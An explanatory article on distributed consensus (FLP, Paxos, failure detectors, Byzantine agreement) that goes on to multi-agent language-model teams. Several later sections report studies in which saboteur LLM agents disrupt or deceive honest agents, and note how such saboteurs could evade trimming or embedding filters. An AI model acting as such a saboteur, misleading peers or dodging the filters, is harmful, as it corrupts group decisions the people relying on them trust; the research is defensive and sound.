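Each process starts with an input, 0 or 1, and can make one decision, which it can't change later. Consensus has three requirements:

- *Agreement*: no two processes decide on different values.
- *Validity*: if all the inputs are the same, the processes decide on that value.
- *Termination*: every process that doesn't crash eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Validity excludes useless protocols, such as one that always decides 0. The FLP theorem concerns a weaker task, in which at least one process must eventually decide, and 0 and 1 must each be a possible decision for some inputs. Since this weaker task is impossible, so is the full one.

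In most respects, the model makes the task easy. Processes have unlimited memory and can send a message to all the others in one step, and every message arrives exactly once and unaltered. But messages and processes can be arbitrarily slow, and there are no shared clocks and no way to detect a crash, so a process can't use a time-out to find out whether another has stopped.

Suppose three computers, A, B and C, vote on whether to record a transaction (1) or discard it (0). If each waits for all three votes, one crash makes the others wait forever. If each waits for only two votes, counting its own, and treats a tie as 0, they may disagree. For example, suppose A and C vote 1 and B votes 0. A receives C's vote first and decides 1, while B receives A's vote first, sees a tie and decides 0. The proof covers every possible protocol, including those with more rounds of messages.

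### Some starting point leaves the outcome open

A configuration is *open* (the paper's term is *bivalent*) if the processes could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on what happens next. Otherwise, the outcome is *fixed* at 0 or at 1, even if no process has decided yet or can tell what the decision will be.

The proof assumes that some protocol always reaches consensus despite one possible crash, and derives a contradiction. The first step is to show that at least one starting configuration is open. Here are four starting configurations, each of which differs from the next in one input:

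| Inputs of A, B and C | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, because of validity |
| 0, 0, 1 | ? |
| 0, 1, 1 | ? |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, because of validity |

If none of them is open, the outcome must change from 0 to 1 between two neighboring rows. Suppose it changes between the second and third rows, which differ only in B's input. Now let B stop before it does anything. A and C must still decide, because the protocol tolerates one crash. They never hear from B, so they receive the same messages in both cases and make the same decision. If they decide 1, the second row wasn't fixed at 0, and if they decide 0, the third row wasn't fixed at 1. So at least one of the two rows is open, and the same argument works wherever the change occurs.

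This step depends on the possibility of a crash. If no process could crash, every process could wait for all the inputs and apply the same rule to the complete list.

### Delivering a message without settling the outcome

Suppose the configuration is open and a message m is waiting for A. The second part of the proof shows that A can receive m, perhaps after some other steps, with the outcome still open afterward.

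Suppose this were false, so that delivering m always fixed the outcome, however many other steps came first. Say delivering m immediately would fix it at 0. Since the configuration is open, some sequence of steps leads to a decision of 1. Either m arrives during that sequence or A can receive it at the end, and in both cases the outcome just after its arrival must be fixed at 1. So m fixes the outcome at 0 if it arrives now, and at 1 if it arrives after certain other steps.

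We can go through those other steps one at a time, checking after each which outcome delivering m would fix. The answer is 0 at the beginning and 1 at the end, so it must change at some step s. Delivering m just before s fixes the outcome at 0, while delivering it just after s fixes the outcome at 1.

Suppose s is a step by a different process, such as B. Neither step affects the other, so "m, then s" and "s, then m" lead to the same configuration. But the outcome would have to be fixed at 0 after one order and at 1 after the other, which is impossible.

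If s is a step by A itself, the order can matter, but only A knows what it was. If A falls silent just before both steps, B and C can't tell whether it has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. Suppose they decide 0, but A was only slow and now takes step s, then receives m. B and C's steps didn't involve A, so the result is the same as if A had taken its two steps first, which would have fixed the outcome at 1. This contradicts their decision of 0. If they had decided 1, having A receive m before taking step s would contradict that decision too.

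Lynch explains that in any working protocol, the decision would at some point depend on which of two messages reached one process first, and if that process fails, the others can't find out which came first.

### A run that never ends

The last part of the proof uses an imaginary opponent, the *scheduler*, that controls the order of steps and the delays of messages. It starts from an open configuration and serves A, B and C in rotation. On each turn, it first runs whatever other steps are needed to keep the outcome open, then delivers the oldest message waiting for that process. If no message is waiting, the process takes a step without one. The scheduler can continue like this forever. Every message arrives and every process keeps acting, but no process ever decides, because a decision would fix the outcome. The protocol therefore fails to terminate, which contradicts the assumption that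 it always works.

No process crashes in this run, but the possibility of a crash can still prevent agreement because the processes can't safely wait for one another.

A particular protocol makes this more concrete. A, B and C work in numbered rounds, each with two exchanges:

1. Every process sends its current value to all the others and waits until it has two values, counting its own. If they match, it reports that value. Otherwise, it reports "mixed".
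2. Every process waits until it has two reports, counting its own. If both name a value, it decides on that value. If only one does, it adopts that value for the next round. If neither does, it keeps its own value.

This protocol never produces disagreement. Two different values can't both be reported in the same round, because two of the three processes would have to hold each one. And if one process decides after receiving two reports of a value, every other process receives at least one of those reports and adopts the same value.

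But suppose the inputs are 0, 0 and 1, and the values arrive like this:

| Process | Its value | First two values it has | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Its own 0 and C's 1 | Mixed |
| B | 0 | Its own 0 and C's 1 | Mixed |
| C | 1 | Its own 1 and A's 0 | Mixed |

All three keep their values, so every later round can go the same way. A's value does reach B, but only after B has finished the round.

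Having a process switch to 0 when it receives two "mixed" reports would break the first loop, but inputs of 1, 1 and 0 allow another. A receives B's value first and reports 1, while B and C receive each other's values and report "mixed". A and B then base their next values on A's report and a "mixed" one, so both hold 1. C has only the two "mixed" reports and takes 0, so the values are again 1, 1 and 0. By the theorem, every other deterministic fix that preserves agreement and validity also leaves some endless run.

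### What the theorem leaves possible

An endless run requires message delays that keep the processes split in every round. In the version of the protocol where undecided processes keep their values, suppose that either of the other two processes' messages is equally likely to arrive first. From inputs of 0, 0 and 1, the split survives each round with probability 1/2, so the chance that the processes are still split after 20 rounds is about one in a million. The Paper Trail also notes that the chance of entering the endless run can be made arbitrarily small.

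The theorem also allows a protocol that always keeps agreement and validity. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (Grospić, 2026) describes a consensus protocol as a rule for when messages contain enough evidence to settle on a value. The rule may leave the value undecided for now, and FLP rules out only the guarantee that the protocol will eventually decide.

The timing of the crash matters too. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always works if some processes are dead from the start, none dies later and a majority is alive. Each process first waits until it and the processes it has heard from form a majority. It then sends everyone its input and the names of the processes it heard from, and waits for a similar message from each process it learns about. The wait will end because a process that has sent one message was alive at the start and so won't die. Exactly one group of processes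 will have heard, directly or indirectly, only from one another. Every live process can identify this group, so they all apply the same rule to its members' inputs.

Another way around the theorem is to require only *approximate agreement*, in which processes start with real numbers and have to end up with numbers that are close together. Lynch and her colleagues found an asynchronous algorithm for this. In each round, a process discards some of the most extreme numbers it receives and averages the rest. Approximate agreement would be enough for sensors estimating a temperature, but not for computers deciding whether to record a transaction.

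*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) criticizes how people routinely cite the theorem as proof that distributed consensus is impossible. Fischer and colleagues concluded only that their result showed a need for more realistic timing assumptions, or for weaker requirements such as termination with probability 1.

### Breaking the tie with coins

*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) weakens the termination requirement. The three-process protocol above is a small case of Ben-Or's protocol, except that in his, a process that receives only "mixed" reports tosses a coin to choose its next value.

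Whenever the scheduler makes all three processes report "mixed", each tosses a coin. The coins match with probability 1/4, and when they do, all three processes decide in the next round. The chance of 50 such rounds without a match is less than one in a million. Ben-Or proved that the processes decide with probability 1 against any scheduler, even one that bases its choices on every past coin toss, although an endless run remains possible.

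Brooker (2014) warns that the processes need not decide on the majority's input. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, they may all decide 0, because validity applies only when the inputs are unanimous.

The protocol requires a majority of the processes to keep running, and it can be slow in large groups because the processes' coin flips rarely all match. Twenty coins do so only about once in 500,000 tries. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of processes. The expected number stays constant if the number of possible crashes is at most on the order of the square root of the number of processes.

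### Time limits that hold eventually

Most real networks fall between perfect punctuality and arbitrary delay. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies two such cases. In one, message delays have a fixed limit that the designer doesn't know. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the *global stabilization time*.

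If a protocol treats every process that misses a guessed time limit as crashed, too short a limit may soon make all the processes count as faulty. The protocol then guarantees nothing about their decisions. Dwork and colleagues therefore designed protocols that keep agreement and validity however long messages take. Only termination depends on the time limit, which has to hold just long enough for the processes to finish.

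For crash faults, their method makes repeated attempts, each led by a coordinator. The coordinator looks for a value acceptable to a majority of processes and asks everyone to *lock* it. If a majority does so, the coordinator decides on that value. A process with a lock accepts no other value, but it releases the lock if it learns of a lock on a different value from a later attempt.

Suppose A leads the first attempt and proposes 1. A and B lock 1, so A decides 1. A then crashes. C has heard none of this and leads the next attempt with an input of 0. It needs a majority, which now has to include B, and B's lock rules out 0, so C can propose only 1.

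Any protocol of this kind works only if more than half of the processes keep running. If any two of four processes A, B, C and D might crash, A and B must be able to decide without hearing from C and D, and vice versa. If the messages between the pairs are merely late, the pairs can then reach different decisions.

Lynch describes this work as a precursor of Paxos, Leslie Lamport's widely used protocol for keeping several copies of a changing database identical. Paxos reaches consensus on each update in turn. A process that wants to propose an update first chooses an attempt number higher than any it has seen. It asks the others to ignore lower-numbered attempts and report the latest proposal they have accepted. Once a majority has replied, the proposer must put forward the reported value with the highest attempt number, or can choose its own if none was reported. The group has chosen a value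 when a majority accepts it in the same attempt. Any two majorities have a member in common, so a later proposer always learns of an earlier choice.

Paxos can still run forever. A might get a majority to join attempt 1, but B then starts attempt 2 before anyone accepts A's value. A then starts attempt 3, which blocks B, and so on. In practice, engineers have one process act as leader and use time-outs to decide when to replace it. If two processes act as leader for a while, they can delay a decision but can't cause disagreement.

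### Guessing who has crashed

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace the impossibility to the difficulty of telling whether a process has crashed or is only "very slow". They give each process a *failure detector*, a list of the processes it currently suspects have crashed. The lists can be wrong and can differ between processes.

When a majority of processes are correct, a failure detector that meets two conditions is enough for consensus. First, every crashed process must eventually be permanently suspected by some correct process. Second, there must be a correct process that no correct process suspects after some point. A detector can meet both conditions while making infinitely many mistakes about the other processes.

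Most failure detectors use time-outs. Each process regularly announces that it is alive. If B hears nothing from A for 10 seconds, it suspects A. If A's announcement then arrives, B stops suspecting A and waits longer next time, perhaps 20 seconds. If the gaps between announcements never exceed a minute, B eventually stops making this mistake. In a fully asynchronous system the gaps could keep growing, and no algorithm can guarantee both conditions, because such an algorithm would make consensus possible, which FLP rules out. With a suitable protocol, a detector that keeps making mistakes can prevent a decision but can't lead processes to decide differently.

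A system called Isis used a more drastic method. It forced any process suspected of having crashed to crash, which made the suspicion true but also stopped processes that were only slow.

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists one more way around the theorem, which is to give processes stronger synchronization tools than messages. For example, processes might share a variable that each can read and change in one indivisible step. A process checks whether the variable is empty, writes its input there if so, and decides on whatever the variable now contains. Every process therefore decides on the first value written, without waiting for any other process. This works despite any number of crashes, as long as the shared variable remains available.

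### Lost messages and divided networks

People often confuse FLP with two results about networks that lose messages. In the *coordinated attack* problem, two generals camp on opposite sides of a city and communicate through messengers who may be captured. They must attack together or not at all, and they may attack only if both are ready.

Suppose a plan has both generals attack after a certain number of messages have arrived. The general who sent the last message can't know whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. The other general must then attack too, having received one message fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, until both attack without having received any. But a general who has received nothing can't know that the other is ready.

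This proof doesn't involve crashes or slow generals. DevPath's *FLP Impossibility* notes that lost messages prevent guaranteed consensus even in a synchronous system. Sending more messengers helps in practice. If six messengers each have an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance of losing them all is one in a million.

The *CAP theorem* is about copies of data on a network that may split into parts. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch later proved it. Suppose two copies of a bank account both show $100 when the connection between them fails. A customer withdraws $100 at the first copy, and another customer asks for the balance at the second. If the second copy returns $100, the two no longer behave like a single account, so the system has lost *consistency*. If it waits for the connection to return, the system has lost *availability*.

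*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that researchers knew about this trade-off in the 1970s. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* presents it as one example of a more general conflict between safety and liveness in unreliable systems. FLP is another example, but in FLP every message eventually arrives and processes may wait, whereas CAP requires an answer even while the copies cannot communicate. A majority protocol such as Paxos gives up some availability. If the network divides five copies into groups of three and two, the group of three can continue and the group of two has to wait.

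### When an AI agent goes silent

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a 2026 blog post, argues that FLP applies to teams of language-model agents. It responds to people who expect the next generation of models to solve coordination problems without special protocols. Many different programs would satisfy a request for an app that tracks recipes, so agents building parts of it have to settle on compatible choices, which the post treats as a consensus problem. It argues that message delays have no limit, because an agent may spend thirty seconds or three hours on a task and may not read a message until it finishes reasoning or a program it is running ends. Agents can also crash, or start a command that never finishes.

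Suppose three agents have to choose between two file formats. A prefers one, B prefers the other, and C has sent nothing for 40 minutes. C may be stuck or about to reply. A and B have received the same messages in both cases, so they can't tell which is true, however well they reason. The FLP theorem applies even to perfect reasoners, because it doesn't limit a process's memory or the rule it uses to choose its next step.

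A more capable agent could still make a better guess. If it knew that 99% of similar tasks finish within 20 minutes, it would suspect C and usually be right. In Chandra and Toueg's terms, it would be a better failure detector, though still a fallible one. A bound on message delays wouldn't solve the problem either. Dwork and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, even with such a bound, consensus can't be guaranteed if one process may crash and the processes' relative speeds are unbounded.

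The blog post goes beyond the theorem in places. It concludes that agents can't guarantee both consensus and software that meets the user's specification. FLP is only about agreeing on a value, and agents can agree on a bad program. The post also describes agents that keep reversing each other's design choices. This might happen simply because the team has no rule for when a choice becomes final.

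*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) examines that problem. Agents often revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. Decisions are permanent by definition in FLP's model, but a team of language models needs a mechanism to make them permanent, such as an ordinary program that records the decision and rejects later changes.

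Other writers also find the comparison useful but incomplete. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that agents, like networked computers, work concurrently with only a partial view of the task, but that their failures can be "semantic and probabilistic". Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, makes the same distinction and recommends adapting methods that already work in distributed systems. FLP doesn't explain every failure to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents failed mostly because they ran out of time or stopped converging, and the theorem didn't apply because the test was synchronous.

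Programmers who discussed the blog post objected that FLP covers only deterministic protocols, while language models usually choose their words partly at random. They are right that the theorem doesn't apply directly. However, Ben-Or's coins work because the rest of his protocol prevents disagreement and uses a coin only when a round is undecided. Random variation in what agents write doesn't prevent disagreement, and it isn't limited to undecided rounds. A designer who wants the benefit of randomness can have an ordinary program toss the coin.

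Another objection was that people also work at unpredictable speeds and stop replying, yet large groups of them have built systems such as Linux. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the theorem prevents AI teams from completing large projects. But the theorem rules out only a guarantee of success, so the example is consistent with it, and the post acknowledges that people already ship software built by agents.

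The simplest remedy is to set a time limit and have the team treat any agent that exceeds it as crashed. If the limit is too short, the team throws away useful work. The post suggests letting agents check whether one another's programs are still running, but notes that a running agent can still be stuck.

A late agent, C, may also return after the team has replaced it and continue to change files that its replacement is now working on. To prevent this, the team can terminate C before starting the replacement, as Isis would have done. Alternatively, the team can number the attempts, as Paxos does, and have the shared storage reject changes from any attempt but the latest.

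## Agreement when some members send false messages

A member with a Byzantine fault can do more damage than one that crashes, because it can send different messages to different members. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proves that, in a synchronous system without signed messages, a rule can guarantee agreement despite B Byzantine members if and only if the group has at least 3B + 1 members. Tolerating one Byzantine member therefore requires a group of at least four. According to Lamport's note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one.

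Each member starts with a private value. By the end, all honest members must hold the same list of everyone's values, and the list must show the correct value for every honest member. A liar's entry can be anything. The honest members can then apply the same rule to the list, such as a majority vote.

The procedures below assume that messages arrive unaltered, and that the receiver knows who sent each one and can tell when one is missing. Detecting a missing message requires time limits. Without them, the FLP theorem rules out guaranteed agreement even if the only possible fault is a single crash.

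### Why three members are not enough

Suppose A has to tell B and C its value, which is 0 or 1. B and C then tell each other what they heard. Here are three possible runs:

| Run | Liar | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B | B tells C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | 1 | "A said 0" | "A said 1" |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | "A said 0" | "A said 1" |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | "A said 0" | "A said 1" |

In run 1, A is honest and its value is 1, so B must record 1. In run 3, A is honest and its value is 0, so C must record 0. In run 2, B receives the same messages as in run 1, so it records 1, and C receives the same messages as in run 3, so it records 0. B and C therefore disagree in run 2, although both are honest.

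The name "Byzantine" comes from a later version of this argument. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who surround a city and must all attack or all retreat, even though some are traitors. They warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal reasoning like this, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The rigorous proof in the 1980 paper constructs three complete runs and shows that the confusion remains no matter how many rounds of messages the members exchange.

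The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose a rule worked for nine members, three of them liars. Then three people could each run the programs of three members, and one dishonest person would control only three liars. The rule would therefore let three people reach agreement when one of them is dishonest, which is impossible, so no such rule exists.

### How four members manage it

In a group of four members, A, B, C and D, each member first sends its value to the others and then passes on the values it received. B has three reports of A's value, from A, C and D. B records the value that at least two of the reports give, or "none" if all three differ.

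If A is the liar and sends 1 to B but 0 to C and D, B, C and D each receive one report of 1 and two of 0, so they all record 0. If D is the liar, B gets A's true value from both A and C, so D's report makes no difference.

With more liars, members have to pass on reports of reports, for B + 1 rounds in all, and the number of messages grows quickly. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, sharing one member's value takes 9 messages in a group of four with one liar, 156 in a group of seven with two, and 3,609 in a group of ten with three.

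### What signatures change

A digital signature lets any member check who wrote a message. A liar can still sign two different values or refuse to pass a message on, but it can't alter what another member signed. In run 1, C can't claim that A sent 0, because C has no 0 signed by A. In run 2, A signs both 1 and 0. B and C discover this when they exchange the signed messages, so both record "none".

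Pease and colleagues proved that honest members can obtain the same list however many liars there are, provided messages are signed. But if the liars make up half the group or more, they can supply most of the entries and win a vote on the list. Lamport's note gives 2B + 1 members as enough to handle B liars with signed messages, which keeps the honest members in the majority.

A signature proves who sent a message, not that the message is true. An agent can sign a wrong answer, and this matters more for language models than for computers that report a clock reading.

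### Dropping the highest and lowest values

Approximate agreement is easier to reach than exact agreement. To allow for B members that send false messages, each member drops the B lowest and the B highest of the group's numbers in each round, then averages the rest.

Suppose five honest members hold 20, 22, 25, 27 and 30, and there are two liars. Each member drops two numbers from each end and keeps three:

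| The liars report | All seven numbers | Numbers kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30 | 20, 22, 25 | 22.3 |
| 0 and 50 | 0, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 50 | 22, 25, 27 | 24.7 |
| 24 and 26 | 20, 22, 24, 25, 26, 27, 30 | 24, 25, 26 | 25.0 |
| 50 and 50 | 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 50, 50 | 25, 27, 30 | 27.3 |

Without trimming, two reports of 0 would pull the average down to 17.7, and two reports of 50 would push it up to 32, both outside the range of the honest values. Trimming prevents this. At most two of the numbers are false, so any false number below all the honest ones is among the two lowest, and the member drops it. The member likewise drops any false number above all the honest ones. It may keep a false number such as 24, but that number lies within the honest range. The liars can still influence where in that range the group ends up.

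Now suppose the liars report 0 and 0 to the members with 20 and 22, and 50 and 50 to the other three. The first two members move to 22.3 and the other three to 27.3, so the gap between the highest and lowest honest values falls from 10 to 5. If the liars do the same in the next round, the two members move to 24.0 and the other three stay at 27.3, which narrows the gap to 3.3. Sending different values to different members slows agreement but doesn't prevent it.

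With seven members and two liars, a plain average of the three remaining numbers can leave as much as two-thirds of the gap after a round. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), improved on this by averaging only some of the remaining numbers, in this example the lowest and highest. They proved that the gap then at least halves in every round if the group has more than three times as many members as liars, so a gap of 10 shrinks to less than 1 in four rounds. Without time limits on message delivery, the group must have more than five times as many members as liars.

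Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't reduce the group size needed. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could always agree to attack within ten minutes of one another. The commander could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between copies the other's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times are at most ten minutes apart, so they can't make opposite decisions. The three generals would then have reached exact agreement, which is impossible.

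### Groups of small language models

These theorems are about members that follow a fixed rule. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested groups in which a language model controls each member. Every agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, it proposes a number, gives a reason, reads everyone else's proposals and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The outcome counts as valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

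The researchers ran this game 600 times without any saboteur, using two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B reached it in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 4 reached it more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Most of the failed runs stalled.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In runs with no saboteurs, the larger model succeeded 75.4% of the time without a warning that saboteurs might be present, but only 59.1% of the time with one. Runs with the warning also took twice as long.

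An ordinary program would win this version of the game every time. All the agents receive the same proposals, so each could announce its starting number and then adopt the lowest one announced. The agents' prompt instead contained instructions to look at what most agents were proposing and to help the group converge, with no rule for what to do when every number is different.

In a second test, the researchers added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents and ran each setting 25 times. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, so the saboteurs mostly did harm by preventing any agreement.

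The validity condition is stricter here than in the 1980 theorem, and no rule can guarantee it. If nine honest agents announce nine different numbers, any working rule must choose one of those numbers. But the other agents would see no difference if the agent that announced it were a saboteur only pretending to have started with it. This impossibility doesn't explain the results, because most of the failed runs never reached agreement.

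### A trimming filter around the model

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) combined language-model agents with the trimming method. The experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, for 15 honest agents and a varying number of saboteurs. The agents again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but any common number counted as success. Each agent saw only the proposals from the previous round. In the filtered version, an ordinary program removed the lowest and highest proposals before the model saw the list and chose its next number.

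With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly all of the 30 trials at each setting. In the main experiment, the program knew exactly how many saboteurs there were. In practice, a designer would know only an upper limit, so the researchers also ran ten trials at each setting in which the program always dropped six numbers from each end:

| Saboteurs | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
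|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row shows that the filter increases agreement even when there are no saboteurs to exclude. It leaves the 15 honest agents only two or three numbers from the middle of the list, and they probably agree more often because they have so few to choose from.

Giving the unfiltered agents more time didn't reliably help. With two saboteurs, they agreed in 4 of 10 trials after 10 rounds, 7 of 10 after 20 and 2 of 10 after 30. The results vary this much because there were only 10 trials at each length. Even ten successes out of ten are limited evidence, since a method that works 75% of the time would produce them in about one of every 18 sets of ten trials.

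The saboteurs were also easy to beat. They were told to push toward the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers, but were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that saboteurs who chose numbers inside the honest range could evade it. In both studies, each saboteur also sent everyone the same number, so the experiments did not test what happens when saboteurs tell different members different things, which is the behavior that makes three members too few in the theorem.

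### A rule that exists and a rule that agents follow

The 1980 theorem guarantees that, for a large enough group, there is a rule that works whatever the liars do. A language model and its prompt also define a rule, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this rule works. When 15 Llama agents fail to agree even though only two saboteurs are present, the failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents aren't following the rule from its proof.

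A success can't contradict the theorem either. With 15 honest members, agreement can be guaranteed against at most seven saboteurs, but the filtered agents kept agreeing when there were more. The theorem implies only that some strategy would have defeated them, and these saboteurs didn't use it.

A filter preserves only part of the original guarantee. If it removes enough numbers, those that reach the model lie within the range of the honest agents' numbers. But the proof that the gap between agents shrinks depends on averaging the remaining numbers, and the model may not do that. If half the agents held 22 and the other half 27, the two halves could swap numbers forever. A designer who needs the full guarantee can have the program average the numbers too, and use the models only to supply the starting numbers.

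### Tests with newer models

In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026), five agents faced a more realistic decision. They had to plan the software for an emergency medical app, and each had its own priority, such as security or low cost. They stated their positions on six design questions as numbers between 0 and 1. In each round, they read other agents' numbers and reasons, along with a weight for how much influence to give each agent.

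The researchers tested three ways for agents to communicate with each other, using GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. They ran each of the nine combinations of model and communication method once, without saboteurs. Eight runs reached the required closeness in 9 to 18 rounds. The ninth, in which Claude agents all communicated with one another, used up its budget just short of the required closeness.

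The agents' prompt included an instruction to move toward agreement in every round. In tests without that instruction, they often moved further apart. Even with it, disagreement among the GPT agents rose in two of the rounds in which every agent communicated with every other agent.

Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas proved limits on time and cost, and argue that these apply to any model that averages the positions it receives. Real models average only roughly. If the Claude agents had applied their weights exactly, disagreement would have fallen to a quarter of its previous level each round, and two rounds would have been enough. Instead, it fell to about three-quarters of its previous level each round, and nine rounds weren't quite enough.

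More capable models aren't always more likely to coordinate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) measured how often agents coordinate through a shared memory without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in 50 of 50 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40 of 40. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. The split between the two Claude models appeared again in a second round of trials. A designer who switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume that the group will coordinate as well as before.

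Teams also fail in different ways. In *Sanzaru* (2026), agents had to work out a shared way of communicating before they could solve a task. Communication problems caused about 75% of the losses for Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because the team never settled on a shared code. For Gemini 3.8 Flash they caused only 30%, and a larger share of its losses came from wrong reasoning after the code was in place. (Language models classified the failures, so these shares are approximate.)

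Honest agents can also disagree because they have different information. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent gets part of the data, and all of them must find the same answer. In one run, 49 of 50 agents submitted 619 and one submitted 631. In another, 100 agents produced 12 different answers, although 86 agreed. One agent submitted after hearing from only 28 of 100. A majority vote would hide most of these differences, but they matter if each agent acts on its own answer. In a successful run with ten agents, each checked its understanding with two neighbors before submitting.

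### Agreeing on text

Trimming requires values that can be ordered from lowest to highest. Paragraphs of advice have no such order, so researchers have looked for something else to trim.

One option is to score the answers. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), some agents write answers and others, called evaluators, score each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators exchange their scores using a protocol that prevents anyone from sending different scores to different members. Each evaluator then combines the scores with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 82 and 85 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the median is 80, while the average is 49.4.

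All honest evaluators apply the same formula to the same scores, so they choose the same answer. The method requires a majority of honest evaluators, and it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

Agents can also do the scoring and trimming themselves. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each agent scores its neighbors' answers, drops up to a fixed number of those that score worse than its own, and rewrites its answer using the rest. An earlier method let agents report their own confidence, which a saboteur can exploit by always claiming to be certain.

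Lee and colleagues tested both methods on groups of seven, with four strong agents, two weak ones and one such saboteur. For a set of 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents used GPT-5, the weak ones used GPT-4o, and all seven could communicate with one another. The agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% with the earlier method but barely changed with the new one, ending at 69.5%. The new method doesn't guarantee that the agents finish with the same answer, and it works only if they can recognize bad answers.

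Bad answers are hardest to recognize when a saboteur gives the right conclusion for false reasons. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents, two of them saboteurs, judged climate claims and explained their verdicts. A program converted each explanation into a point in space, so that explanations with similar meanings would lie close together, and accepted only those near the rest.

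The filter failed because honest agents explained themselves in very different ways. A cutoff wide enough to keep 90% of the honest explanations would also have let in most of the corrupted ones. When at most 5% of honest explanations could be rejected, counting shared words caught between 38% and 80% of the corrupted ones, depending on the type of attack, while the original filter caught at most 8%.

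Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their voting procedure. In one case, five honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. The two saboteurs voted with the three, creating a tie. The procedure always resolved ties as "supported", so the honest minority's verdict won. Requiring a lead of one vote fixes this case, but guaranteeing that two saboteurs can never overturn the honest agents' most common verdict requires a lead of three. With that requirement, the group reached a decision on 72% of claims instead of 90%.

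The most effective change was requiring agents to answer in at most six words instead of writing an explanation. This reduced the typical distance between an honest answer and the center of the group by a factor of about 20, while the corrupted answers stayed as far away as before. The test was small, with eight claims and an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Honest answers this short are often nearly identical, so a program can compare them directly, and the group can use the ordinary protocols for exact values.

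## Private objectives that add up to a collective goal

An agreement protocol specifies each agent's next action. An engineer can instead give each agent a private objective, such as a score to maximize, and let the agent work out its actions. The inverse problem is to find scores that lead the agents to the collective goal even though each considers only its own score.

### How private savings raise the total cost

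*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) shows how badly chosen objectives can do harm. In its example, six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a wide one. If x drivers use a narrow road, each spends 10x in time or tolls, and on a wide road each spends 50 + x. With three drivers on each route, everyone spends 30 + 53 = 83.

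Then somebody builds a shortcut, which costs 10 + x and lets drivers use both narrow roads. The first driver to try it has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But this driver is now the fourth on the second narrow road, which adds 10 to the cost of each of the three others there. Leaving the wide road lowers the cost by 1 for each of the two drivers still on it. The total cost rises by 26, from 498 to 524. If everyone keeps choosing the route with the lowest cost, two drivers end up on each of the three routes, and each driver's cost is 92. This is *Braess's paradox*, in which a new road makes every journey worse.

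### A reward for the difference an agent makes

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to reward each agent with the collective value minus the value had that agent been absent. If G is the collective value and a is the list of everyone's actions, agent i's *difference reward* is:

D<sub>i</sub>(a) = G(a) − G(a without i)

Agent i's action doesn't affect the second term, so if only agent i changes its action, its reward and the collective value change by the same amount. For the drivers, the collective value is the negative of the total cost. Taking the shortcut would lower the first driver's difference reward by 26, so the driver stays on the old route.

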